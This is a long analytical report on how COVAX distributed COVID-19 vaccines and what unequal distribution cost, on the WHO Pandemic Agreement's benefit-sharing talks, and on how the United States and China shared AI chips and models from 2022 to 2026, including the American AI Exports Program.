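Three organisations led COVAX. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) helped pay for vaccine development. Gavi, a partnership of governments, UN agencies, drug companies and charities that pays for vaccines in poor countries, raised the money for doses and negotiated the contracts. The WHO drew up the rules for dividing the doses. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, handled much of the buying and shipping.

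The plan had five steps:

1. Richer countries would join as self-financing members. They would pay some money up front and commit to buying their share of the doses.
2. Donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries and territories. *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines* puts the income limit for this group at $4,000 per person a year.
3. Gavi would combine the demand of both groups and sign contracts for many different vaccines, so that members would still get doses if some of the vaccines failed.
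4. COVAX would divide each delivery in proportion to population until every member had an offer of enough vaccine for 20% of its people. That would protect health workers, older people and others at high risk in every country first.
5. Only then would it weigh need, giving priority to countries where the virus posed a greater threat.

COVAX was the first attempt to buy and allocate a vaccine for the whole world, according to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation that Gavi's board commissioned. COVAX had 193 participating countries and territories.

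The weakness of the fourth step was that it ignored doses countries had bought elsewhere. Suppose COVAX had 3 million doses to divide between a rich country of 10 million people, most of them already vaccinated, and a poor country of 20 million with no vaccine. The rich country would still get 1 million doses. COVAX actually allocated Britain 270,000 doses for the spring of 2021, although 60% of Britons had received a first dose by June.

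Most doses still went to poorer countries, because most people in COVAX's member countries lived there. COVAX also had legal obligations to its paying members, and its staff worried about penalising countries for getting vaccines on their own. In September 2021, COVAX began to favour countries with low vaccination rates.

### Why rich countries also bought separately

*International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* reports that COVAX encouraged self-financing countries to treat it as an "insurance policy" in case the vaccines they had chosen failed, and left them free to sign their own contracts too. Brazil valued COVAX for this reason. Colombia found buying through COVAX legally simpler than buying directly from companies, and had received 34% of its doses that way by October 2022.

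The richest countries had less use for COVAX's insurance because they could afford contracts with several companies. Their governments wanted to vaccinate everyone, while COVAX aimed at first to cover 20% of each population. COVAX also could not tell them when their doses would arrive, whereas a direct contract gave a government its own claim on a company's output. The EU, for example, took AstraZeneca to court over late deliveries.

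COVAX was also slower to start. Its organisers were still working out a strategy in mid-2020, when Operation Warp Speed was already under way. By the time they settled the design, the United States, the EU, China and Russia had indicated that they would not buy through it. Other rich countries, including Britain and Canada, joined but kept their own contracts.

The separate contracts took away the buying power COVAX was counting on. In August 2020, COVAX had a supply contract with one manufacturer, while the United States had deals with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses if the vaccines worked.

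### Late money and one main supplier

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion for the poorer countries, but only $400 million had arrived. Most governments needed approval from their parliaments before they could pay, and Gavi would not use its own reserves in the meantime.

It is less clear that the lack of cash delayed deliveries. Some of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed blamed it for slow negotiations, while some senior insiders said it had never held up a finished deal. COVAX also took months to reach agreements with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson even after it had plenty of money. Pfizer signed in January 2021, but for only 40 million doses.

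COVAX relied most on the Serum Institute of India. In 2020 Gavi agreed to buy 200 million doses from it at $3 each and paid half the price in advance, with the Gates Foundation taking on the financial risk. The Serum Institute could use this $300 million to expand its factories. It was due to supply 64% of the doses that COVAX allocated for the first five months of 2021.

Poor countries had often waited years for new vaccines, but COVAX's first international shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, less than three months after rich countries began vaccinating. Within another six weeks, COVAX had sent 38 million doses to 100 countries. Then India halted exports, and COVAX lost its main supplier. The factories that Gavi had helped to expand now supplied India, which had received about 867 million doses from the Serum Institute by October.

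Cooper and colleagues think it was reasonable for COVAX to rely on the Serum Institute, because the company was experienced and cheap, and no other was clearly able and willing to supply as much so early. COVAX signed contracts with six more companies between May and July, but several had no approved vaccine yet or could deliver little that year.

By the end of 2021 COVAX had delivered 957 million doses, less than half its target. Most of the shortfall was in the self-financing group, which received about 110 million of a planned 950 million doses, largely because its members had bought vaccine elsewhere. The donor-funded countries received 833 million, not far below their target of 950 million.

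But most of those doses came in the last few months of the year. Low-income countries suffered most from the delay, because they got 79% of their vaccine from COVAX in 2021, compared with 1.3% for self-financing high-income countries.

### Donated doses

COVAX's designers had left donations out of the plan because of what happened in 2009, but after India's halt, COVAX had to rely on them. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng (2022) calculate in *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* that donations made up about 60% of COVAX's deliveries in 2021.

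In December 2020 COVAX had asked donors to give early, in large and predictable amounts, and to let it decide where the doses went. France made the first donation in April 2021, of 105,600 doses. More than half of the year's donations to COVAX arrived in its last six weeks, after most donors had offered two doses to all their adults. Promises ran well ahead of deliveries:

| Donor | Share of its pledge delivered by the end of 2021 |
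|---|---|
| Belgium, Denmark and Sweden | All |
| United States | 43% |
| France | 37% |
| Canada | 31% |
| United Kingdom | 22% |

The table makes some donors look worse than they were, because governments had until mid-2022 to deliver part of what they had promised. But a dose delivered in 2022 was much less useful to a country that had needed it in the spring of 2021.

Many donated doses were also hard to use. The head of the WHO said two-thirds of them had less than three months before they expired. A health ministry might learn of a shipment at short notice, then have to find syringes, train staff and get the vaccine to remote clinics within weeks. Some countries refused shipments, and some doses expired.

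Donors often chose the recipients too. *The Lancet* reported, using figures from Gavi, that donors had earmarked 75% of the doses COVAX had received by October 2021. An earmark could be as broad as "poorer countries only", so it did not always distort the allocation. But all 8.1 million doses that Spain had given through COVAX by mid-November went to Latin America. The independent experts who checked COVAX's allocations warned that earmarking threatened fairness and asked donors to stop.

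Drug companies caused some of the delays. A government usually needed the manufacturer's consent to donate through COVAX, partly because the two sides had to agree on who would be liable for any serious side effects. Moderna and the EU did not settle terms for 70 million doses until mid-November 2021.

### From shortage to surplus

By early 2022 COVAX had more vaccine than countries could use. Rich countries were donating their surplus just as COVAX's own orders arrived, and interest in vaccination was falling.

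By the end of 2021 COVAX had sent low-income countries enough vaccine to give 22% of their people a first dose, but only 9% had received one from any source. Gavi had expected the World Bank and others to pay for vaccination campaigns. When that money was slow to arrive, Gavi approved $775 million of its own in June 2021, months after the first shipments.

In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, vaccines went to provinces that still had refrigeration from earlier Ebola campaigns, and moving them elsewhere was almost impossible. By the time COVAX's doses arrived in Senegal, demand had fallen, partly because of false rumours about AstraZeneca's vaccine. More reliable supplies early in 2021 would have helped Senegal but would not have solved the Congo's transport problems.

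COVAX persuaded manufacturers to cut its firm orders from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). About 9% of its vaccine went to waste before reaching any country. COVAX staff considered this waste acceptable if it meant having enough doses. Canada's auditor general had defended that country's large orders on similar grounds. In the 92 poorer countries, the share of people with a full first course of vaccine rose from 28% in January 2022 to 52% that November.

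COVAX closed at the end of 2023, after shipping 1.98 billion doses to 146 countries and territories. It had bought 53% of them and received the rest as donations. Though short of cash in 2020, it ended with about $2.5 billion that it could not spend on vaccine, which donors and Gavi redirected to other uses.

### How many lives did COVAX save?

Gavi's *COVAX update* (2023) estimates that COVAX's doses had prevented 2.7 million deaths in the donor-funded countries by the end of 2022. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths* attributes the estimate to researchers at Imperial College London.

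As with PEPFAR, the figure comes from a model of how many more people would have died without the help. Researchers also have to separate the effects of COVAX's doses from those of other vaccine doses.

The estimate depends on how many deaths the researchers assume there were. In an earlier global study, the Imperial group estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in 2021 when its model used official death counts, and 19.8 million when it used excess deaths. Excess deaths are those above the normal number, and they include people who died without a COVID-19 test. Some countries might also have found other vaccines without COVAX, so the scheme may not have saved all 2.7 million people.

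Gavi cites an estimate that all COVID-19 vaccines together prevented 13.3 million deaths in the 92 countries by the end of 2022, which puts COVAX's share at about a fifth. The group includes India, which lowers that share because it vaccinated its people mainly with doses it had bought itself. COVAX's late deliveries probably lowered it too, because many people had already caught the virus by the time they were vaccinated. In low-income countries, though, COVAX's share was about three-quarters.

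### The United States and COVAX

The Trump administration refused to join COVAX in September 2020, objecting to the influence of the WHO and China. Membership alone might not have changed much, since Britain and Canada joined and still put their own people first. But without the United States, COVAX lost a very large potential buyer just as it was trying to negotiate its first contracts.

Congress approved $4 billion for Gavi's COVID-19 work that December, while Trump was still president. Joe Biden brought the United States into COVAX after taking office in January 2021 and promised the money in February, with half to be paid quickly. The United States gave money months before it gave many doses. Its contracts with Pfizer, Moderna and other companies barred it from using their doses outside the country, so officials had to renegotiate before donating any.

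In June 2021, when the United States was running out of people willing to be vaccinated, Biden announced an order of 500 million Pfizer doses for COVAX. In September he doubled the order to one billion. About 700 million of those doses counted as American donations, and COVAX paid for the rest under the US contract.

These were new doses made for COVAX, so they came more predictably than other countries' leftovers. But Pfizer's vaccine needed extremely cold storage and special syringes, which many recipients lacked. Cooper and colleagues report that the United States had earlier discussed giving cash but instead tied some of its support to Pfizer's vaccine. With cash, COVAX could have chosen a vaccine that was easier to deliver, although in mid-2021 few companies could have supplied as much.

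De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng point out that the deal also suited the United States. It supported an American company and kept its production lines busy, and in an emergency the government could have used the Defense Production Act to take the doses back. The gift was no less useful to the people who received it, but Americans who still wanted a vaccine gave up little under the deal.

The United States was the largest donor in 2021, giving about 320 million doses, or 41% of all donated doses, through COVAX and directly. China came next with 12% and Germany with 11%. By 2023 American donations had reached nearly 700 million doses, short of the 1.1 billion Biden had promised, but by then many countries no longer wanted more.

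### Was the design at fault?

Ann Danaiya Usher's 2021 article in *The Lancet*, *A beautiful idea*, described how rich countries' separate deals had left COVAX short of vaccine. That December the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the scheme a broken promise. The charity objected, among other things, that COVAX left too much power with drug companies and that poorer countries had played little part in designing it.

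De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng blame COVAX's structure as well as its donors. Its rules on donations were voluntary, and it could not punish a government or company that broke them. Donor governments and the drug industry had seats on Gavi's board. COVAX publicly thanked donors that were delivering late and did not answer the researchers' questions about earmarking.

COVAX's leaders mostly blamed export bans and hoarding. Senior staff told Cooper and colleagues that confidentiality agreements limited what they could say about companies, and that public criticism would not have moved rich governments under pressure from their own voters. Supporters argued that access would have been even more unequal without COVAX. The evaluation by Cooper and colleagues found serious faults, but Gavi's *COVAX Facility and COVAX AMC formative review and baseline study summary* accepts it as "generally balanced".

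The two independent evaluations support parts of both arguments. Cooper and colleagues agree that the designers consulted poorer countries too little and expected too much solidarity from rich ones. They think more openness about late deliveries might have put useful pressure on companies. But they doubt that COVAX could have outbid rich countries, even with more money at the start, or forced companies to share their know-how. RTI International is more positive about 2022 and 2023. It finds that COVAX worked well in those years, from fundraising to delivery, but it also concludes that COVAX did not achieve equal access.

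The design probably delayed COVAX somewhat and lost it a good deal of trust. COVAX could have prepared for donations sooner and stopped allocating doses to well-supplied countries. Neither change would have given it many more doses in the spring of 2021, when the countries that controlled most of the supply were keeping it. Cooper and colleagues advise planners of future schemes to assume that rich countries will serve themselves first.

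### COVAX and the United States on the six measures

Donors gave more than $12 billion, but they seldom gave up doses that their own people were waiting for. The United States gave a first $2 billion in cash and agreed to pay $3.5 billion for the first 500 million Pfizer doses. Together, these came to about 0.02% of its GDP in 2021, roughly what it spent each year on PEPFAR.

| Measure | COVAX | United States |
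|---|---|---|
| How much | 1.98 billion doses | Nearly 700 million donated doses by 2023, plus at least $2 billion in cash |
| To whom | 146 countries and territories; about 89% of doses went to the donor-funded group | Mostly poorer countries, through COVAX and directly |
| On what terms | Free up to a limit for donor-funded countries, which had to accept liability for side effects | Free, but mainly one American company's vaccine |
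| How soon | From February 2021, but mostly after the middle of that year | Money from early 2021; large donations only after every American adult could get a vaccine |
| At what cost to the giver | More than $12 billion from all donors, but few doses that their own people still needed | About 0.02% of GDP for the first $5.5 billion, and little delay for Americans |
| For how long | Nearly three years of deliveries, ending in December 2023 | About two years of large donations, until demand fell |

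## What unequal distribution cost, and the rules agreed since

Much of the COVID-19 vaccine that poorer countries received in 2021 came after the virus had spread widely there. Epidemiologists' estimates of how many lives an earlier or more equal supply would have saved range from about 157,000 to several million. Economists have also estimated what the delay cost rich countries.

### How researchers count preventable deaths

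Nobody can observe how the pandemic would have gone with a different distribution of vaccine, so researchers simulate it:

1. They divide each country's people by age and by whether they can still catch the virus, have it now, have recovered or have had a vaccine.
2. They adjust how fast the virus spreads in the simulation until the simulated deaths match the real ones.
3. They run the simulation again with more vaccine, or earlier vaccine, and usually leave everything else the same. Researchers call this imagined alternative a counterfactual.
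4. They subtract the second death toll from the first.

The timing of doses can matter as much as the number. Suppose that without vaccines, a wave would kill 3,000 people in a country, and that vaccination cuts a person's risk of death by 90%. Vaccinating a random half of the population before the wave would save 1,350 lives. Giving the same doses after two-thirds of the deaths had occurred would save 450. Real models also include people who never catch the virus because those around them are vaccinated.

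### Three groups, three counterfactuals

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, produced the estimates of 14.4 million and 19.8 million lives saved worldwide. They also estimated how many more people would have lived if every country had met the official vaccination targets for 2021. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, modeled the same world supply divided equally among 152 countries. Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*, modeled 20 poorer countries as if they had vaccinated at the American rate.

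| Study | Counterfactual | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Every donor-funded COVAX country fully vaccinates 20% of eligible people | 156,900 |
| Watson and colleagues | Every country fully vaccinates 40% | 599,300 |
| Moore and colleagues | Countries share the same supply equally from the start | 1.3 million |
| Moore and colleagues | The same, and countries that give up vaccine lift restrictions more slowly | About 3.6 million |
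| Gozzi and colleagues | The 20 countries vaccinate as fast as the United States | 54% to 94% of each country's deaths |
| Gozzi and colleagues | The 20 countries get no extra doses but start when the United States did | 6% to 50% of each country's deaths |

The first estimate is low mainly because the target was only 40%, while high-income countries had fully vaccinated 69% of their people by December 2021. Watson and colleagues also scaled up each country's actual programme, so a country that started late still starts late in the simulation. But in low-income countries, where vaccines saved about 180,000 lives in the first year, meeting the target would have saved another 200,000.

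Moore and colleagues come closest to estimating what sharing could have achieved, because they move doses from rich countries to poor ones. They estimate that deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries but risen by 22% in high-income countries. Vaccinating the world's oldest people first would have limited that rise to 16%, because rich countries have older populations and would have kept more of the vaccine. If countries had shared only after offering vaccine to everyone over 40, most of the benefit would have been lost, because few got that far before the middle of 2021. Sharing once everyone over 65 had been offered vaccine would have preserved much more of the benefit.

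The 3.6 million figure is much less certain. It follows from the death rates that Moore and colleagues report and depends on their assumption that dangerous new variants appear only as infections accumulate. In their simulation, the Delta variant never arises if there is enough sharing and caution. But scientists have traced Delta to samples taken in India in late 2020, before vaccination could have made much difference.

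Gozzi and colleagues added doses without taking them from other countries, so their higher estimates measure the benefit of a larger vaccine supply, which sharing alone could not have provided. In Indonesia, vaccinating at the American rate would have prevented about 149,000 deaths by October 2021, while starting earlier with no extra doses would have prevented 38,000. Angola and Zambia began vaccinating three or four months after the United States, but starting earlier would have helped them only moderately because they had so few doses.

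A fourth model also suggests that the world needed both more vaccine and fairer shares. In *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access*, Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole (2023) calculate that dividing the existing doses equally would not have stopped the pandemic. Stopping it in about a year would have required vaccinating 60% more people under the actual distribution, or 32% more under an equal one.

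Models that change only the supply probably overstate what poor countries would have gained, since many also had trouble getting doses to people.

### A much lower estimate of lives saved

In 2025 a team led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University estimated that COVID-19 vaccines had saved 2.5 million lives worldwide from 2020 to 2024 (range 1.4 million to 4 million). According to The Washington Times (2025), that is about 17 million fewer than earlier studies had suggested, and 90% of the people saved were 60 or older. The team calculated one life saved for every 5,400 doses, compared with one for every 280 based on the figures from Watson and colleagues.

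Part of the difference comes from the periods studied. Watson and colleagues studied the first year, when many doses went to older people who had never had the virus. Ioannidis's team also counted billions of later doses, including boosters for people who already had some protection. But the difference in periods can't explain why the Ioannidis total for nearly five years is so much smaller than the Watson total for one year.

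In their no-vaccine counterfactual, Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have mixed just as much as they did with a vaccine. On that assumption, 31.4 million people would have died in a single year, compared with about 18 million in the whole pandemic up to then. But as hospitals filled, governments would surely have brought back restrictions and many people would have stayed at home, which Watson and colleagues acknowledge they did not try to predict. The vaccines would then have prevented fewer deaths than the model estimated, but they would also have spared people long lockdowns.

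Uncertain death counts add to the problem. Watson and colleagues' estimate of lives saved in low-income countries is about nine times as large when they use excess deaths instead of official deaths, and much of the excess-death data for those countries comes from a model.

If vaccines saved fewer lives, sharing them would have saved fewer too. Reducing Moore and colleagues' estimate of 1.3 million in the same proportion would leave about 160,000, though this is rough because the studies cover different periods. Unequal distribution in 2021 probably caused at least 100,000 deaths and perhaps more than a million.

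### What rich economies stood to lose

Sharing vaccines might also have paid for itself. In early 2021, Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues modelled how outbreaks in poorer countries would affect rich ones through trade, using data on 35 industries in 65 economies (*The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations*). If an outbreak closes a Moroccan wiring supplier, for example, a German car factory that relies on it can't finish its cars, even if everyone in Germany is vaccinated. Moroccans who are ill or under lockdown also buy fewer German goods.

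The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), whose research foundation supported the work, publicised the most striking result in *The Economic Case for Global Vaccination* (2021). The paper put the possible loss to rich economies at $4.5 trillion in 2021. The ACT-Accelerator, the international programme for COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines that included COVAX, still needed $27.2 billion, so the return on funding it would be about 166 times the investment.

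That ratio falls quickly under other assumptions. *Cheaper To Fund Global Vaccines Than Suffer Economic Pandemic Fallout, Finds Study* (Cullinan, 2021) gives the programme's full cost as $38 billion. A month after the ICC's summary, Çakmaklı and colleagues put rich economies' losses at between $204 billion and $2.6 trillion.

| Loss to rich economies | Cost of the programme | Loss divided by cost |
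|---|---|---|
| $4.5 trillion, the highest January estimate | $27.2 billion still needed | 165 |
| $4.5 trillion | $38 billion in full | 118 |
| $2.6 trillion, the highest February estimate | $38 billion | 68 |
| $204 billion, the lowest February estimate | $38 billion | 5 |

The highest and lowest February estimates are based on the same course of the pandemic. They differ because the higher one includes shortages of imported parts and assumes that firms can't find substitutes. That assumption is reasonable for a few weeks but less so for a whole year.

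All four ratios are probably too high, because they compare the losses that vaccinating everyone would have prevented with the cost of a programme that initially aimed to vaccinate only a fifth of each population.

The largest estimates did not hold up well. Advanced economies grew by more than 5% in 2021, despite serious shortages of parts, and many middle-income countries got far more vaccine than the worst scenario assumed. In a later version of their paper, Çakmaklı and colleagues estimated that world output would fall by nearly 1% if rich countries vaccinated only their own people, compared with almost 8% in their worst case of February 2021. They now estimate that rich countries would earn a return of 178% on paying for vaccination elsewhere, or $2.78 back for each dollar spent, which is still an excellent investment but far below 166 to one.

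### Why self-interest was not enough

Governments had good reason to doubt the early figures, because the ICC's estimates of what the United States would save ranged from $45 billion to $1.4 trillion. But even the lowest estimate exceeded the $27.2 billion gap, so if American officials had trusted the range, they should have been willing to cover the whole gap themselves.

The later, smaller return helps explain why each country might wait for others to pay. In the ICC's highest estimate, the United States receives about 30% of the rich world's gain. If that share also applies to the later figure, a dollar spent by the United States would have returned $2.78 to rich countries as a whole, but only about 83 cents to Americans. Rich countries would have gained by paying together, but each could have done better by letting the others pay, and smaller countries had even more reason to hold back.

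Çakmaklı and colleagues assumed that rich countries could vaccinate all their own people and pay to vaccinate people in other countries. In early 2021 there weren't enough doses for both, however much anyone paid. The economic case for building more factories and buying vaccine for poorer countries was therefore strong, but it didn't show that a rich country would gain from giving up doses its own people were waiting for.

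Epidemiologists disagree about that harder choice. Moore and colleagues found that equal sharing would have raised deaths in rich countries unless they kept restrictions longer. But *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all*, a study that used air traffic records to model the spread of the virus between countries, describes ways of sharing that would not have harmed the regions producing the vaccine.

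The first result would have worried a politician more than the second would have reassured them. Voters would notice a delay to their own vaccinations within weeks, while sharing would take months to show its benefits, which would come from preventing deaths and factory closures.

### A promise to share next time

In December 2021 the WHO's member states decided to negotiate an agreement on future pandemics. Their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its main provision for sharing vaccines is called pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Countries would quickly share the samples and genetic data that companies need to develop vaccines, tests and treatments for dangerous new viruses and bacteria. In return, companies that joined the scheme would give the WHO a share of these products.

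The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reports the share as 20% of products as they are made, with at least 10% donated and the rest available at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these products according to need. The Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* says companies "would aim" to provide the 20%, under legally binding contracts with the WHO.

If every manufacturer had met that target in 2021, the WHO would have received about 2.2 billion of the 11.2 billion doses made that year, at least 1.1 billion of them free. The 2.2 billion total is more than twice what COVAX delivered in 2021. Under the new scheme, the WHO would also receive its share from the first batches onwards. But nearly half the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries, so 20% would still be much less than an equal share.

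Negotiators found it harder to agree on sharing know-how. According to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), this was the last point in dispute, with some countries insisting that technology transfer be strictly voluntary and others wanting stronger obligations. The final wording leaves much for governments to decide, because some rich countries wanted to protect their companies' technology. Governments keep their rights under trade rules to override patents.

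### The missing annex

The agreement is not yet in force. Countries can't sign or ratify it until the Assembly adopts an annex containing the detailed PABS rules, and sixty must then ratify it for it to take effect. Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex. After a two-week meeting in November, they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

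The main disagreement is over how firmly to link the two halves of the bargain. Developing countries want standard contracts that spell out in advance what a company owes. The EU opposes them, and its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach", according to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

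African countries have proposed going further. Under their plan, samples and data would stay with the countries or regions that collected them, and a manufacturer would get access only after accepting those countries' or regions' terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

These countries are trying to protect the only leverage they have. If a company can download a virus's genetic sequence from an open database, it may not need to join the scheme. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the rules for laboratories and databases were among the questions still open after the September 2026 talks. Tighter control would give poorer countries a stronger claim to vaccines, but it could also slow research in the first weeks of an outbreak, when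 a delay would hurt everyone.

### The United States leaves

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO and to stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been the WHO's largest funder and is home to several of the companies whose vaccines the scheme would need.

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the United States would also stop funding Gavi. He accused Gavi of neglecting vaccine safety, which it denied. The Biden administration had promised Gavi about $1.6 billion over five years. As with PEPFAR, a new president had abandoned commitments that other countries' health programmes relied on.

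American companies could still sign contracts with the WHO. But the US government would have no obligation under the agreement to let their doses leave the country, and it could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first.

### Would the promise hold in an emergency?

Experience gives some reason to doubt that commitments to supply vaccines will hold. The United States put off its promised flu vaccine donations in 2009 when production fell behind. Gavi's advance payment to the Serum Institute did not keep doses coming once India halted exports, because a contract with a manufacturer can't bind the government that controls the border.

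The Pandemic Agreement does little to change this. It gives the WHO no power to order a government to change its laws or policies, and nobody could force a country to export vaccines during a severe wave.

Advance contracts could still help. In 2021 they put rich countries ahead of others, and the EU mostly let companies honour them even when its own people were short of doses. If the WHO had signed contracts too, companies would have to plan for its share from the start, and a government that wanted those doses would have to take them openly. Contracts with factories in many countries would also protect the WHO against any one country's export ban. WHO members agreed a similar scheme for pandemic flu in 2011, but no flu pandemic has tested it.

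Keeping the promise would slow vaccination at home. A country that could vaccinate all its adults in 150 days would need more than five weeks longer if it gave up a fifth of every delivery. Governments might accept that delay in a mild pandemic, or once they had vaccinated their older people. In a severe pandemic, the countries with the factories would be under the most pressure to break the promise just when other countries most needed the doses.

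## What the leading AI states have shared so far, 2022 to 2026

More than a billion people use AI, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It has spread mostly because companies sell it or give away basic versions to attract customers. Governments have had more influence over advanced chips and the strongest models. The United States leads in both and has been selective about who gets them. China has fewer chips to offer, but its companies let anyone download many of their best models.

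### How far the market has spread AI

The price of using AI models has fallen very quickly. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024.

Open-weight models have no usage fee, but running them requires hardware. In a common compressed format, each of a model's parameters takes about one byte of memory. A model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on a good phone. Some leading Chinese models have a trillion parameters and need about 1,000 gigabytes, which takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Such chips have often sold for $25,000 or more, and at that price the 13 chips cost at least $325,000. Users can rent the hardware instead if they have the money and a good internet connection.

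Use is still very uneven. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that in the second half of 2025, 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14% in poorer ones. The gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year. These figures are rough because Microsoft derives them partly from use of its own products. People don't have to live in a leading AI state to use the technology. The United States was at 28%, behind Singapore at 61% and the UAE at 64%.

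Computing power is much more concentrated than the use of AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, and China 15%. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, so cheaper AI services did not help them directly.

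### Who could buy American chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, which it intended to grant only rarely. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the Gulf states, partly because chips sold there might end up in China. But it was willing to make deals. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, with American approval, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment.

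In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups:

- Eighteen allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy almost without limit.
- About 120 other countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and most of Africa, could each import roughly 50,000 top chips through 2027. They could double that by signing a security agreement with the United States. Small orders did not count towards the limit.
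- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none.

Buyers in every group would have paid the full price. At $25,000 a chip, 50,000 chips cost $1.25 billion, so the limit mattered far more to India or the UAE than to Malawi, which could not have afforded that many. The groups still ranked countries by how much the United States trusted them, and many governments in the middle group resented this.

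The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced the tiers.

Individual deals took their place. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, mostly for American companies to use. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large. That November the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting rules. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, which could pay for the chips, got more of them than most allies' companies had.

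Even China got some concessions. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. The administration reversed the decision in July. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter quoted by Phenomenal World (2025). In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The most advanced American chips remain off limits to China.

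### The American AI Exports Program

Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI systems. It called for proposals the following April. In September 2026 the administration began calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the American AI Exports Program is now the American SI Exports Program. It works like this:

1. An American company forms a consortium with others and designs a package that covers chips and data centres, data systems, models, security and applications.
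2. The Commerce Department decides whether the package serves the national interest.
3. US officials offer approved packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". The sellers may get faster decisions on export licences and help in applying for federal loans or guarantees.
4. A foreign buyer picks a package and pays for it.

The rules, set out in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), favour American suppliers. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans must normally own most of any company whose model is in the package. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its home country. A consortium can't include Chinese companies, even as subcontractors or local partners.

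The rules don't require a discount for poor countries. A consortium may propose to train local workers, but it doesn't have to. It must name its foreign competitors in each market, and its case is stronger where buyers have already shown demand and American help could persuade them to choose American technology over, say, Chinese. A poor country would therefore have a weaker claim to that help if China weren't competing to supply it.

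By July 2026 the department had received 78 applications. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times as many as expected (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026), but former Commerce officials thought it was far fewer than expected (GPPi, *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe*, 2026). The department approved the first 33 consortia on 16 November. One of them, led by the software company Salesforce, sells AI agents that run on its own cloud service (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal, without offering a full package. It is too early to say how many foreign buyers the programme will attract.

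### Is the programme a form of sharing?

In a Department of Commerce press release (2026), Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, described the programme as "sharing a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". Whether it counts as benefit sharing depends on whether it gives other countries anything they could not have bought anyway.

In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, an article for Just Security, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) see this as the AI exports programme's main danger. They want the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy, and warn against simply approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

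Federal finance could determine whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a Kenyan company wants to borrow $100 million for a data centre, and banks would charge it 12% interest. With an American guarantee, it pays 7%. The guarantee saves the company about $5 million in the first year, and may be why the data centre gets built. If a bank would have lent at 7% without the guarantee, the programme has added very little, even though American officials could announce a $100 million project. Under the rules, no one is entitled to finance or an export licence.

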